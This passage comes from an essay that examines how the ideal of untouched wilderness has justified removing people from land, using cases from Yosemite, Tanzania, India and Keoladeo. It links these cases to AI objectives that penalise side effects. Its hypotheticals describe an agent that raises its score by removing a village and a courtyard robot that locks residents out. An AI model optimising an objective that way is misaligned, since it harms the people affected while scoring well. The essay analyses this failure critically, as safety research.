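Cronon objected mainly to how the ideal affects people's thinking. If nature is real only where it is pristine, human presence spoils it and people have no proper place in it. The ideal then can't help anyone decide how to live well in a place they use. It may even give people an excuse not to try, since someone who thinks of the wilderness as their true home can take less responsibility for the town where they live. He also warned about exporting the ideal, because protecting a rainforest could come to mean protecting it from the people who live there.

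Cronon valued wild land and supported protecting it, and he wanted people to see that a tree in a garden is also part of nature.

### The defenders' reply

Many conservationists thought he had given their opponents an argument to use against them. The biologist Donald Waller answered in a 1998 essay, *Getting Back to the Right Nature*, that even if the idea of wilderness is a human creation, wild places contain real species and natural processes that disappear from heavily managed land. *Keeping the Wild*, a 2014 collection edited by George Wuerthner, Eileen Crist and Tom Butler, argues more broadly that other species need room to live free of human control, and that people already take far more than their share of the Earth.

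Dave Foreman, a wilderness activist, also disputes some of the history. He argues in the collection that Native populations were spread unevenly across North America, so people had changed some regions a great deal and others very little. If he is right, calling the whole continent a garden is as misleading as calling it untouched. Researchers probably have to assess the evidence region by region, and whatever they find can't settle what managers should want.

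The defenders are right that a flawed history doesn't make a goal worthless. People can adopt a good goal for bad reasons or pursue it unjustly, and a wolf's need for a large territory doesn't depend on what the Romantics thought about mountains.

But the argument that other species need room supports a different goal from keeping land uninhabited. If the goal is for wolves to survive, people are a problem only to the extent that they harm wolves or their prey, so a family that harms neither can stay. The intact forest mappers' own reasons for valuing these forests fit the goal of giving species room better. They value the forests for wildlife and stored carbon, and credit the lack of roads with limiting poaching. All of that is compatible with the Indigenous communities who live in many of them.

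The defenders could answer that goals about effects are hard to enforce. Managers approve each new cabin because it does little harm, and after fifty cabins the wolves are gone. Landres and colleagues give a similar reason for counting every deliberate manipulation of a wilderness equally, however small, since many small actions can add up to a large impact. A ban on habitation is crude but easy to check. This is a good argument for stopping new building on empty land, but a much weaker one for removing existing residents, because their effects can already be measured.

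Some defenders also value restraint for its own sake. Landres and colleagues quote the historian Roderick Nash, who wrote in 2004 that in protecting wilderness "we deliberately withhold our power to change the landscape". This principle applies to governments, developers and park managers. It doesn't obviously apply to a village that never had much power over the landscape, and an agency shows little restraint when it clears the village.

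### What "untouched" means

Two valleys could have the same trees, soil and animals in the same places, even though nobody has ever lived in the first and officials moved a village out of the second. After the officials broke up the foundations and planted trees, eventually no test could tell the valleys apart. Only the first is untouched, because the word describes a place's history as well as its present state. An objective that scores only the present state must score both valleys equally.

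The philosopher Robert Elliot made a related point in *Faking Nature* (1982), about mining companies that promise to restore the land afterward. He compared a restored landscape to a forged painting and argued that even a perfect copy lacks some of the original's value because of its origin. That origin may matter little to an owl, which can nest in either landscape, but it matters a great deal for what an agent will do.

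If the agent scores only the valley's current state, it can raise its score by removing a village, because it can then clear the houses, replant, and score as high as if nobody had ever lived there. Removing the village can't achieve that score if the agent scores the valley's whole history, because the village will always be part of it. The agent may still want to prevent further changes, which gives it a reason to keep newcomers out and possibly to move residents as well.

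Most of the texts and measures judge land by its appearance rather than its history. Congress asked for land that "generally appears to have been affected primarily by the forces of nature". The Leopold board wanted an illusion, and Potapov and colleagues look for signs of human activity in satellite images. Appearance is easier to check than history, and each of these standards could be met by removing people and the traces they left.

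One part of the wilderness character scheme does cover history. To assess the quality called "untrammeled", staff count deliberate manipulations of nature, so spraying herbicide on invasive weeds counts against an area even if native plants recover. Landres and colleagues start counting when an area becomes legal wilderness, so fires that Indigenous people lit before that date don't count against it, and neither does an earlier eviction that emptied it. AI researchers who penalize side effects also have to choose a starting point for comparison, which they call a baseline.

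## What happened to the people who lived on such land?

Nobody knows how many people governments have moved off land to protect it. By 2006, Brockington and Igoe had compiled 246 eviction reports from published work, student theses and unpublished papers. Twenty-six were general overviews, and the other 220 were about particular places. Of those 220, 105 mentioned only that officials had removed or restricted people, often without giving a date or the number of people, and 55 examined in detail how people made a living afterward.

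Opinions of this literature differed widely at the time. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and Peter Coppolillo, in a 2005 book on conservation, called it "a massive cataloguing of past, recent and ongoing abuses". David Wilkie and his colleagues, who were starting a study of new parks in Gabon, saw little empirical evidence that parks were bad for local people.

Brockington and Igoe disagreed with both. They thought Wilkie's group was ignoring or dismissing many documented cases of harm, but also that the phrase "massive cataloguing" made the evidence sound far better than it was. The reports covered 184 protected areas out of more than 100,000. About 5,000 of those areas are strictly protected and larger than 100 square kilometres, which makes them likely to have affected rural people. Even if all 184 were among these 5,000, the reports would cover less than 4% of them. Many of the reports came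 from campaigners who wanted to alert the world to a loss and didn't explain their methods.

The coverage is also uneven. Brockington and Igoe searched only English-language work, and more than 60 of their reports came from southern and eastern Africa, the region they knew best. Publications surged after 1990 because historians had begun to look into old evictions, and most of the parks they covered date from before 1980. Brockington and Igoe inferred that eviction had been relatively rare in South America, which had few reported cases and little research of this kind. This inference seems weak, because a region where few historians had looked would produce few reported cases even if evictions were common.

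Displacement by development projects is better documented than displacement by parks, and the numbers are much larger. In Redford and Fearn's *Protected Areas and Human Displacement* (2007), a collection from the Wildlife Conservation Society, Arun Agrawal and Kent Redford cite estimates that dams, roads, mines and similar projects had displaced between 100 and 200 million people since 1980. Critics of conservation were claiming that parks had displaced tens of millions, on much weaker evidence. Agrawal and Redford also note that the World Bank and other development lenders had guidelines for displacement, while none of the major conservation organisations had a coherent set.

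### The dispute over Central Africa

The best-known regional estimate comes from the sociologist Michael Cernea and Kai Schmidt-Soltau. In 2005, Schmidt-Soltau wrote that Central Africa had more than 120,000 "conservation refugees", that governments and conservation organisations planned to resettle 170,000 more, and that 250,000 people would have to host them.

Curran, Sunderland and colleagues (2009), in *Are Central Africa's Protected Areas Displacing Hundreds of Thousands of Rural Poor?*, replied that nobody had been physically removed from any protected area created in the region over the previous decade. They traced the large figures to case studies in six countries that Schmidt-Soltau had published in 2003. He, Cernea and others then repeatedly reused the data in later papers, so the apparent body of evidence was largely one dataset. Cernea and Schmidt-Soltau had themselves described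 most data on displaced people as "rough estimates".

Schmidt-Soltau and Curran and colleagues gave very different figures for how many people were resettled from Korup National Park in Cameroon. Schmidt-Soltau put the number at 1,465. Curran and colleagues put it at 189, in 23 households, all from one village that moved in February 2000. The move cost about $22,000 per household, which used up so much of the budget that the project suspended its plans to move the other five villages. The park's managers then began looking for ways to let them stay. Those villages seem to have avoided removal because moving them cost too much.

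Curran and colleagues call the village's move voluntary, but they also report that officials had been telling residents since the early 1980s that resettlement was inevitable, and that in 1986 the new park removed the legal basis for the enclaves where three of the villages stood. The villagers hired a lawyer the following year. They may have wanted to leave by 2000, but by then they had been told for nearly twenty years that they would have to.

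Much of the dispute is about the word "displacement". Cernea's definition includes people who lose access to land, even if they never lived on it. Curran and colleagues count only physical removal, so counts of 120,000 and zero displaced people could in principle both be correct for the same region. Agrawal and Redford prefer the narrower meaning, because the broad one obscures the plight of people who have lost their homes.

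Schmidt-Soltau defended his work in the same issue of the journal. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because he was defending his own research and eight of the challenge's twelve signatories worked for the Wildlife Conservation Society, WWF or the German aid agency GTZ. Those eight knew the parks well and had reason to defend them.

The figure of 120,000 is too poorly supported to use as a count of people evicted. But the figure of zero covers only physical removal from new parks, and it leaves out Korup, which became a park in 1986. Curran and colleagues accept that parks inevitably harm some of their neighbours, and say nobody has the data to measure how much.

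### Who was allowed to stay

The reason for an eviction may be unclear even when the eviction is well documented. Brockington and Igoe found that where eviction was still common, other arguments were also involved. Officials in Tanzania talked about environmental degradation, and officials in Thailand about the benefits of forests. Officials in Botswana wanted to move people out of parks so that those people could become "proper citizens".

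An agency that removed a village but allowed a hotel to stay did not simply want land without people.

In 1851, during the California gold rush, a state militia called the Mariposa Battalion entered Yosemite Valley to remove the Ahwahneechee, the people who lived there. It burned their homes and stores of acorns and took captives to a reservation. Some soon returned. This first removal had nothing to do with a park. Congress gave the valley to California as a public resort in 1864, and Native families went on living there for about another century, working for the hotels and selling baskets to visitors.

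The National Park Service ended this gradually. Around 1930 it replaced the main Native village with small cabins. In 1953 it limited the cabins to permanent park employees and their families, and tore them down as people left. All the cabins were gone by the end of the 1960s. The historian Mark David Spence tells much of this story in *Dispossessing the Wilderness* (1999), one of the few works that Brockington and Igoe classify as detailed.

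The pristine ideal explains almost nothing about what happened in Yosemite in 1851, when the militia was making the area safe for miners. It explains more of the later removal, but not all of it, because the hotels, shops and staff housing stayed. Visitors liked to see Native people, and for some years the park held "Indian Field Days" for them, where participants wore the costume of Plains tribes who had never lived in California. But officials found an ordinary, poor village unsightly. It is hard to explain without prejudice why they thought cabins spoiled the valley but hotels did not.

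The Jenu Kuruba gathered honey in Nagarahole, a forest in the south Indian state of Karnataka, long before the state made it a national park and then a tiger reserve. From the 1970s on, forest officials moved many of them out, and some became labourers on nearby coffee estates. Many conservationists see the later moves differently. In "Free to Move", a chapter in Redford and Fearn's collection, K. Ullas Karanth and Krithi Karanth call resettlement in this part of Karnataka voluntary. Some families may well have wanted land of their own and a school nearby. But the government set both options, and the alternative was to stay in a park where the law banned farming and grazing.

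In May 2025, about fifty Jenu Kuruba families walked back to a village site inside the reserve. They said officials had forced them out decades earlier and that they had a legal right to return. Forest officials disputed this.

The official reason for removing people from Nagarahole, protecting tigers, is a serious one because the park has one of the densest tiger populations in India. But the state was willing to let paying guests stay in the forest. In the 1990s it leased a lodge inside the park to the Taj hotel group, and the project stopped only because local Adivasi (Indigenous) organisations went to court and won.

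When the British colonial government closed the Serengeti to the Maasai in 1959, it set up the neighbouring Ngorongoro Conservation Area, in what is now northern Tanzania, and promised that herders and wildlife would share the land there. Later governments withdrew parts of this promise, and in the 1970s they removed the families living on the floor of the Ngorongoro crater and banned farming in the conservation area.

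In 2022 the Tanzanian government began moving people from the Ngorongoro Conservation Area to Msomera, about 600 kilometres away. It says the moves are voluntary and that the population, which has grown from about 8,000 in 1959 to around 100,000, now threatens the wildlife. Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that the plan covered more than 82,000 people and that the government had cut back health care and schooling in the area, which put pressure on people to leave. Large protests broke out that August after the government removed the area's villages from the official register. In December the president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, promised one commission on the land dispute and another on the relocation.

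Twelve times as many people, with their herds, could affect the wildlife, so the government's reason is plausible. But Ngorongoro is also one of the country's biggest sources of tourism revenue, and the lodges on the crater rim are staying. If pressure on the land were the only reason for people to leave, the government would probably limit the lodges too.

### What Indian law requires

India has the largest official programme of this kind with clear figures. In June 2024, the National Tiger Conservation Authority told state governments that 591 villages, with 64,801 families, remained in the core areas of tiger reserves, and asked the governments to prioritise relocation. By its count, 25,007 families had already moved. The authority describes relocation as voluntary and offers 1.5 million rupees per family.

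The 1972 wildlife law assumes that livestock harm national parks, whereas the Forest Rights Act of 2006 puts more of the burden of proof on the state. The Act recognises the rights of people who live in forests and depend on them, including rights to farm land they already occupied, and it forbids officials to evict anyone until they have decided that person's claim. It also applies to parks and sanctuaries, where people can still be excluded for the harm they cause, but only on a high standard of proof. Before resettling rights holders from a critical wildlife habitat, the state must show that their presence or activities would do irreversible damage and threaten the survival of species there, conclude that coexistence isn't a reasonable option, and get the consent of the village assembly.

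The Act does little for people whose claims never get that far. At a hearing in Bhopal in November 2026, forest communities from the state of Madhya Pradesh accused officials of obstructing claims and carrying out evictions, according to Nitnaware's *20 years since Forest Rights Act* in the magazine Down To Earth.

### The Supreme Court's orders on Tamil Nadu

The most recent large case began when tea workers in Tamil Nadu went to court to claim rehabilitation. They were losing their homes on an estate that had become part of a tiger reserve. The Supreme Court widened the case to the surrounding Agasthyamalai hills, about 3,500 square kilometres in two states. In March 2025 it ordered a survey as the first step in restoring what it called "the pristine forest areas".

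The survey went to the Central Empowered Committee, which advises the Court on forests. It reported 4,601 "encroachers" on 5,073 hectares of forest in Theni district, in and around the Megamalai hills. According to the state's classification, 1,595 of them had permanent houses in the forest and 233 had temporary ones. The other 2,773, or 60%, only farmed there.

On 29 May 2026, in *A. John Kennedy and Others versus State of Tamil Nadu and Others*, the Court ordered the state to prepare an eviction plan within a month, with timelines and measurable milestones. The Court was concerned with more than the land's appearance. Megamalai is the upper catchment of the Vaigai, a river that supplies five districts, and it links the habitats of tigers and elephants. The Forest Survey of India had reported that forest cover and quality were declining and that farms and buildings were plainly visible in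 satellite images. The Court also mentioned commercial cattle grazing, cannabis growing and a "cotton-silk mafia", and noted that 118 of the people on the list were serving or retired government employees.

The judges wrote that many of the occupants were poor, that some families had been there for over eighty years, and that they had often arrived "under circumstances that were not entirely of their own making". Some had come to build dams, others to escape the droughts of the 1950s and 1960s. The Court said that nobody should be displaced without adequate provision for resettlement, but that the need for resettlement couldn't justify putting off eviction indefinitely.

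The Court assessed the state's progress at Megamalai by two figures, which it called "meagre". The state had relocated 66 of 4,601 people and recovered 53 of 5,073 hectares. Neither figure measures the forest's condition or the river's flow, and both improve whenever a person leaves, whether or not that person was doing any damage. The Court also ordered ecological restoration after the evictions, but gave no comparable figure for it.

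The state said it was slow because residents protested and sued, many of them were landless and asked for other land, and the boundaries were uncertain. A drone survey covering 3 square kilometres a day still had 210 square kilometres left to cover, and an election had interrupted the work. The Court accepted that the task was hard but called the state's efforts "hollow promises". If the state fails to comply, the committee may recommend sending in paramilitary forces. The order also protects officials from prosecution for anything they do in good faith during the removals.

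Before the order, the state had cut food rations in one settlement to once a week and stopped weekly livestock vaccination in the hamlets. It told the Court that it was reducing services to encourage people to resettle. The Court went further. It ordered a moratorium on extending welfare schemes, electricity, transport and other utilities in the occupied areas, and gave the state six months to remove its own facilities from forest land.

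Such measures may push people to leave before they have anywhere to go. By the state's count, 1,828 people on the list had houses in the forest, and the state had allocated new houses to 66. The rule against displacing anyone without adequate provision limits forced evictions, but a family that leaves because the bus and the electricity have stopped may appear to have moved voluntarily.

### Who the "encroachers" are

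South First's *'Over my dead body'* (2026), a report from the affected villages, found that the official list gives little indication of how many people live there. The panchayat (village council area) electoral rolls that its reporters checked contain about 20,000 voters. Not all of them would have to move, but cuts to services could affect people who aren't on the official list.

The list may also be wrong about individuals. Residents told South First that it includes some people who hold a patta, or land title, and omits others who don't. One man said that when officials issued titles in the 1970s, some families couldn't afford the five-rupee fee. These accounts are hard to check, but the Central Empowered Committee has said that complete and verified land records for Megamalai don't exist. The Court told the state to proceed at once wherever the boundaries are clear and the forest department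 has already won in court.

Several residents pointed out that the government had helped build the places it now wants to empty. "You built the road here. You gave us electricity," said Perumayi, who is 90 and was born in one of the villages. The committee counted 116 public structures built on forest land without the required approval.

None of the fifteen directions in the May order mentions the Forest Rights Act. Residents and others then asked the Court how the Act applied at Megamalai, and in August the Court told the state to report how many claims it had decided and how many were pending. The November order in *A John Kennedy vs State Of Tamil Nadu* records the state's lawyer as saying that people had long grown silk cotton there, with officials' tacit approval, before the land was reserved forest in its present form. The state no longer allows people to grow it there.

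On 6 November the Court ruled against the growers. According to Nitnaware's *Can't recognise commercial crop cultivation as forest right* (2026), the Court held that growing commercial crops such as silk cotton is completely prohibited in reserved forest and gives no one a right to remain there. People who farm in a forest but don't mainly live there can't claim rights under the Act either. Nitnaware puts the number at risk from the ruling at about 3,000 and quotes experts who believe it dismantles the Act.

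The same order gave other residents a better chance of being heard. LiveLaw's *Commercial Crop Cultivation Cannot Be Recognized As Forest Right* (2026) reported that the Court appointed a committee under a former chief justice, B. R. Gavai, to examine the claims from Megamalai. The Court also set deadlines for the state to complete the legal process, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court appoints ex-CJI Gavai to head panel* (2026). The Tamil newspaper Theekkathir (2026) adds that the committee has five members and will determine how many tribal people and other residents live there, and that the state has 30 days to set up village assemblies. One would expect these steps to come before an eviction plan.

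### Motives in Tamil Nadu

Tourism explains the Court's position at Megamalai much less than it explains what happened at Ngorongoro or Nagarahole. The Court ordered the illegal resorts to close immediately. It also objected to the state's plan to leave the tea company's bungalows, offices and religious buildings standing after the workers had gone. The Court wanted the resorts, the bungalows and the huts all gone, so it applied the pristine ideal more consistently than the park officials at Yosemite did.

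Harm to the forest also explains much of what happened. Five thousand hectares of crops on steep slopes above a river are a real change, but most of the people on the list only farm there and could stop without losing a home. The harm is a weaker reason for removing houses, because the Court could have ordered an end to the silk cotton and then asked what damage the remaining households did.

State control of land also matters, most clearly in the Papanasam area of another tiger reserve in the region. Ninety-nine families there occupy about 10 hectares, and most descend from workers who came to build a dam in 1942. The government has repeatedly offered them land elsewhere, but they have refused, most recently because the new plots had no houses. The Kani, a tribal people in the same area, have received titles under the Forest Rights Act. The two groups' households probably affect tigers in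 much the same way, so the difference between them is their legal status.

Tribal claimants have to show that they mainly live in the forest, depend on it and occupied their land before 13 December 2005. Everyone else also has to prove three generations of residence before that date. The Act counts a generation as 25 years, so they have to show residence since 1930. A family that arrived with the dam in 1942 falls short by about 12 years. One resident told South First that his ancestors came before the 1920s to work on British estates. If he can prove it, his family may qualify to stay.

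## Did the land reach the desired state once people were gone?

Governments that remove people from land usually count how many have left, as India's Supreme Court did at Megamalai. Far fewer measure what then happens to the land, and doing that well means starting before the people leave. Keoladeo, the wetland park in Rajasthan, is a lucky exception because the Bombay Natural History Society began a ten-year study of its ecology in 1980, about two years before the state banned grazing there.

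### Keoladeo without its buffaloes

People made Keoladeo, a wetland in India famous for its birds. The Ramsar Convention's *Mission of the Secretary General and Technical Officer to India* (1990), a report by two officials of the international wetlands treaty, calls it a "totally artificial wetland". Chauhan (2006) traces it to a dam that a local ruler built in the eighteenth century to protect the town of Bharatpur from floods. Later administrators built dykes across a nearby depression, first flooded it from the dam in 1901, and used it for shooting ducks. They also meant it as pasture, and villagers grazed buffaloes in the marsh and cows on the dry ground around it. Water birds came in huge numbers, and Keoladeo became the last known wintering ground in India for the rare Siberian crane.

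By the early 1980s, officials thought the herds had grown too large. The secretary general of the Ramsar Convention heard on a 1988 visit that some herds were commercial operations that had brought livestock from far away, and that limiting numbers or admitting only local people had not been politically possible. Instead, the state finished a two-metre wall around the area in 1981, made it a national park, and in the autumn of 1982 shut out all livestock, about 2,500 buffaloes and cattle. It also stopped villagers from collecting fodder and firewood. The Society's own scientists, including the ornithologist Salim Ali, had strongly recommended the ban, according to Down To Earth's *Put to the horn*.

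Nobody lived inside the park, but many families lost pasture they relied on for their living. *Keoladeo National Park*, a World Heritage datasheet, notes that the state didn't consult them. That November, villagers tried to force their way in and police opened fire. Eight people died according to the datasheet, six according to Vognild's *Flying together*, and seven according to India Environment Portal's *Bird brained decisions* (2000).

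The marsh then filled with knotgrass, which the buffaloes had kept down. Knotgrass dominated much of the wetland in 1983 and nearly all of it by 1984, according to *Keoladeo National Park* (2025), an assessment by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Down To Earth's *The case of the vanishing Siberian cranes* (1993) reports the Society's finding that the weed increased fivefold between 1983 and 1986. *Vegetation dynamics and seed banks of a monsoonal wetland* (Middleton, van der Valk and colleagues, 1991), which surveyed at least 638 one-square-metre plots a year, found that knotgrass covered about half the marsh.

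In years with a normal monsoon, the marsh's plants were producing an estimated 2.5 to 3.5 times as much growth as before. The grass was covering the open water that many water birds need, though the ban would have looked like a success to anyone who scored the park by how green it was. A study by WWF India found that Siberian cranes, which feed on underground tubers, took four times as long as before over each feeding. On the dry ground, ungrazed grass fuelled repeated wildfires.

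In June 1985, managers bulldozed part of the marsh. Middleton's team found that knotgrass covered less than 1% of the cleared area nine months later, compared with 49% elsewhere. Water snowflake, a floating plant, had taken over much of the space. The bulldozers also harmed turtles, which burrow into the mud in the dry season. Down To Earth's *Caught in the wet* cites Lata Vijayan, whose report on the park drew on the Society's study and found cutting, scraping and bulldozing inadequate.

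The Society changed its mind, and its final report in 1991 recommended bringing grazing back. The Rajasthan government had already rejected a Society proposal to legalise limited grazing because it conflicted with national park law, and the park's director was still giving that reason in 2000. Officials did let villagers back in to cut grass by hand between April and July, and by 1993 this had slowed the weed considerably.

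Current Conservation's *Cattle and Conservation at Bharatpur*, a short version of a 2003 paper by Michael Lewis, concludes that lawmakers were wrong to apply one cattle rule to every park in the country. It accepts that grazing has badly damaged some Indian parks and that overgrazing threatens nearly all of them. According to Indian Wildlife Club's *Burning Issues*, many environmentalists accept the finding for Keoladeo but think a larger, less artificial park would benefit from a grazing ban. That's reasonable, because a ban was especially likely to go wrong in a marsh that people had built and stocked with buffaloes.

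### What else was happening at Keoladeo

The decline of the cranes is the best-known part of the story, but it is the weakest evidence that the ban harmed the park. A. S. Brar, who ran the park in the early 1990s, argued that the ban had nothing to do with it. In *Management of Bio-diversity of Keoladeo National Park*, he pointed out that the flock had already fallen from 200 birds in 1961 to 36 in 1982, while the buffaloes were still there. He blamed hunters along the migration route, which crosses Afghanistan. Cranes breed slowly, with each family adding about one bird a year.

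By Brar's figures, the flock shrank by about 8% a year before the ban and about 16% a year after it, when it fell from 36 birds to 5 by 1993. The ban could have made things worse, but the timing doesn't fit well. Other counts show only a slow fall, from 41 birds in 1981 to 31 in the winter of 1987–88, although knotgrass had dominated the marsh for years by then. The collapse came later, after several monsoons had failed. In a flock this small, losing a few birds over Afghanistan could also change the trend.

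In 1993 Brar acknowledged to Down To Earth that the ban had encouraged a weed that crowded out the cranes' food. He also reported that ducks had increased from 2,411 in 1985 to 15,098 in 1991, with no buffaloes in the park, and credited better management. If managers fill the marsh quickly, before the monsoon rain starts the grass growing, deep water holds the knotgrass back. But with only two counts to compare, the increase may be due as much to rain as to management.

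Water may matter more than grazing. The Ramsar Convention put Keoladeo on its list of troubled wetlands in 1990, citing "water shortage and an unbalanced grazing regime". The next year the state finished a dam about 100 kilometres upstream to irrigate farms. In 2004, after three years of poor rain, a state committee decided to release about 8 million cubic metres of water to the park. Farmers camped on the dry riverbed below the dam, and the government backed down after the park had received about half a million cubic metres. *Review of state of environment in Keoladeo National Park* (Prusty, Zeeshan and Shrivastava, 2013) found that water releases depended more on politics than on what the wetland needed.

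There is also disagreement about whether the park still needs buffaloes. *An updated account of mammal species and population status of ungulates* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) argues that bringing them back is a flawed idea because wild herbivores already do the same job. Its surveys found 52 chital, a spotted deer, per square kilometre in 2015, compared with about 10 in 1989, and both deer and feral cattle were most common in the wetland. In 1990 the Ramsar officials had seen the feral cattle grazing only on dry ground, so the animals may have changed their habits since. But a chital weighs about 45 kilograms, far less than a buffalo, and IUCN still listed knotgrass as a threat in 2025, so even if the deer do the same job, they haven't solved the problem.

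There is good evidence that the ban let knotgrass spread, but only poor evidence that it caused India to lose its Siberian cranes, which nobody has reported at Keoladeo since 2002. It would help to compare Keoladeo with a similar wetland nearby that kept its buffaloes through the same droughts, but nobody seems to have studied one.

The villagers' return hasn't solved everything either. In the 1970s people planted mesquite, a thorny tree, in the area, and it spread as the land dried out. In 2007, 25 years after the state had banned villagers from collecting firewood there, the park asked them to cut down the mesquite and let them keep the wood. Relations improved a great deal, but the mesquite grew back. According to IUCN, it is now spreading faster than people remove it, and careless removal may be scattering its seeds.

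### Landscapes that people's fires kept open

Yosemite Valley has a similar history, with fire in place of buffaloes. Galen Clark, the valley's first official guardian, wrote in 1894 that the Ahwahneechee used to set fires every dry season, which killed young trees and kept the groves open. This burning had helped create the open views that visitors came to see. Clark wrote that when he first saw the valley in 1855, it had at least four times as much open meadow as in 1894. Surveys put the meadows at about 750 acres in the 1860s and less than half that by the late 1930s. Conifers grew up in the old clearings and shaded out the black oaks that had supplied the Ahwahneechee with acorns.

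The end of burning was only one cause of the meadow loss. Settlers ploughed and drained some of the meadows. In 1879 Clark himself had workers blast boulders out of the river, which lowered the water level and made the ground drier and easier for trees to colonise. Nobody can say exactly how much of the loss each change caused.

The best measurements of Indigenous burning come from the Western Desert of Australia, where Martu hunters burn patches of spinifex grass to find the burrows of sand monitor lizards. Most Martu had left the desert by the mid-1960s, and many returned in the 1980s. In *Aboriginal hunting buffers climate-driven fire-size variability in Australia's spinifex grasslands* (2012), Rebecca Bliege Bird and colleagues compared land where Martu light most of the fires with land where lightning does. The Martu fires were smaller and closer together. When a dry period followed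 a wet one that had grown plenty of fuel, fires became enormous on the land where lightning started most of them, but stayed small where Martu did.

*Niche construction and Dreaming logic* (2013), a second paper by the same group, found the most sand monitors where the Martu hunt them most heavily. These lizards do well along the edges between recently burnt ground and older growth, and Martu burning creates many such edges. A manager who knew only that the Martu kill the lizards would wrongly expect lizard numbers to rise if the Martu were removed.

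Several small native mammal species also disappeared from the desert around the time the people left. Cats and foxes had spread through the region by then, and they eat small mammals whoever lights the fires, so the larger fires may not be the cause. The Martu results also come from a small population hunting over a very large area, so they are weak evidence about a crowded valley.

In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (2021), Erle Ellis and colleagues used a reconstruction of past populations and land use to estimate that people already inhabited nearly three quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago, including more than 90% of tropical woodland. They found that most of the land conservationists now call "natural" or "wild" has a long history of human use. In those areas, the number of vertebrate species was more closely related to past land use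 than to present land use. They conclude that biodiversity loss has usually come from newcomers taking over land that others were using and then using it more intensively, and seldom from people entering empty land.

This is strong evidence against a target of untouched land, because most places haven't been untouched at any time in the last 12,000 years. It's weaker evidence that people were good for the land. Population figures from so long ago are model estimates, and a few hunters may have lived in a large forest without changing it much. People and animals may also have favoured the same fertile places. And many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, which many researchers attribute at least partly to hunting.

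### Where wildlife came back after people left

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from what is now a 4,200-square-kilometre exclusion zone. Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues analysed wildlife counts from the Belarusian part in *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl* (2015). Helicopter surveys showed elk, roe deer and wild boar increasing during the first ten years. Elk and boar were declining elsewhere in the former Soviet Union around the same time, as rural poverty grew and hunting controls weakened. Later counts of animal tracks found more than seven times as many wolves as in four uncontaminated nature reserves in the region.

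Some biologists, notably Anders Møller and Timothy Mousseau, have found fewer birds and mammals in the most radioactive spots. Even if they are right, large animals as a group clearly did well once people were gone, despite the radiation.

The same paper found that elk, deer and boar were about as common in the exclusion zone as in the four reserves. For these species, the evacuation achieved roughly what an ordinary reserve does. Wolves were more common in the zone, probably because people still shoot them in and around the reserves. The evacuation ended residence, farming, logging, hunting and traffic within a short time, so the counts can't show what would have happened if the villagers had stayed and only the hunting had stopped.

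In the early 2000s, officials resettled most of the Gujjar herders and their buffaloes from the Chilla range, in the east of Rajaji National Park in northern India. Abishek Harihar and colleagues monitored the area with camera traps and found that tigers increased over the next few years. In a 2011 paper, they reported that leopard density fell from nearly 10 per 100 square kilometres to about 2, apparently because tigers pushed the leopards to the edges of the forest, where they ate more livestock.

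Officials moved most of the herders out of western Rajaji as well. But a highway, a railway and a canal cut that side off from the main tiger population, and by the late 2010s only two tigresses remained there. In 2020 the forest department began bringing in tigers from elsewhere. Moving the herders may well have helped in Chilla, where their buffaloes had competed with wild deer for food, but it couldn't make up for the barriers in the west.

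The national evidence is similarly mixed. In *Tiger recovery amid people and poverty* (2025), Yadvendradev Jhala and colleagues found that the area tigers occupy in India had grown by 30% in two decades. Tigers were most secure in protected areas with plenty of prey and no residents, and they spread from there into land they share with about 60 million people. They were more likely to be absent or die out where there was armed conflict, poverty or a lot of land conversion. Defenders of relocation can fairly cite the uninhabited areas from which tigers spread, while opponents can cite the tigers now living alongside people.

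### Which human activities do the damage?

Some human activities do much more damage than others. *The impact of hunting on tropical mammal and bird populations* (Benítez-López and colleagues, 2017) combined 176 studies and found 83% fewer mammals in hunted areas than in unhunted ones. The effect reached as far as 40 kilometres from the roads and settlements that hunters set out from. Christopher Barber and colleagues (2014) found that deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon also clustered near transport routes, with nearly 95% of it within 5.5 kilometres of a road or 1 kilometre of a navigable river.

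This still leaves residents with some responsibility, since villagers hunt and villages are among the places hunters start from, but it suggests less drastic measures to try first. If traders drive in to buy wild meat, closing the road may do more for the animals than moving the village, which may do very little if the road stays open.

The ban at Keoladeo didn't distinguish between activities in this way. According to the Ramsar account, the problem was too many animals, partly because of outsiders. A limit on herd size would have dealt with that directly, but it was thought politically impossible. The total ban ended the buffaloes' useful grazing along with the overgrazing. People still visited the park after the ban, including about 80,000 tourists in 1984.

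### Weeds in the courtyard

The courtyard robot can make the same mistake. In the original example, it loses 1 point an hour to the residents' litter, and locking them out loses it 20 points once. Now suppose the residents also pull up weeds, and that without them the robot would lose 1.5 points an hour to weeds. A robot that doesn't account for the weeding predicts a loss over 100 hours of only 20 points with the gate locked, compared with 100 if it leaves the gate open. With the gate locked, it actually loses 170 points, 20 for locking the gate and 150 for the weeds. Locking raises the hourly loss from 1 to 1.5, so it's the worse plan over any length of time.

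That calculation assumes the weeds grow back at once. Real weeds take weeks, so at first the courtyard would have neither litter nor weeds, and the robot would seem right based on the score.

The robot has made a factual error about what the residents do there, and so has chosen badly by its own objective. If it learns about the weeding, it leaves the gate open.

However, the robot leaves the gate open only because the residents weed. Suppose engineers give the robot a weeding tool that cuts the loss from weeds to 0.3 points an hour. Locking the gate then saves 0.7 points an hour and becomes the better plan after about 29 hours. Or suppose one of the four residents does all the weeding. If the robot can lock out the other three at the same loss of 20 points, its hourly loss falls from 1 to 0.25, and locking them out becomes the better plan after about 27 hours. In both cases, locking people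 out scores better even though the robot's beliefs are accurate.

The remaining error is a moral one, because the objective gives the residents' interests no weight in themselves. The robot therefore tolerates the residents only as long as they're useful. Ecological research can't correct this, because the robot isn't mistaken about anything in the courtyard.

Keoladeo's grass permits mostly corrected the first kind of error. Officials found they needed villagers to cut the grass, and let them in during the months when cutting helped. The permits gave families some fodder and improved relations, but they didn't restore the right to graze, and Chauhan records that the herding community gradually disappeared.

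Rajasthan would have treated the herders far better if it had consulted and generously paid them all, but the marsh would still have filled with knotgrass.

People who oppose evictions often argue that residents are good for the land. Where that's true, as it seems to be for the Martu, it's a strong argument and often the one most likely to persuade a park manager. But it makes people's right to stay depend on what ecologists find. In Chilla, tigers did better after the herders left, so anyone who relies on that argument alone has no grounds for defending a Gujjar family that wanted to stay.

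## Do methods that limit an AI's side effects protect people?

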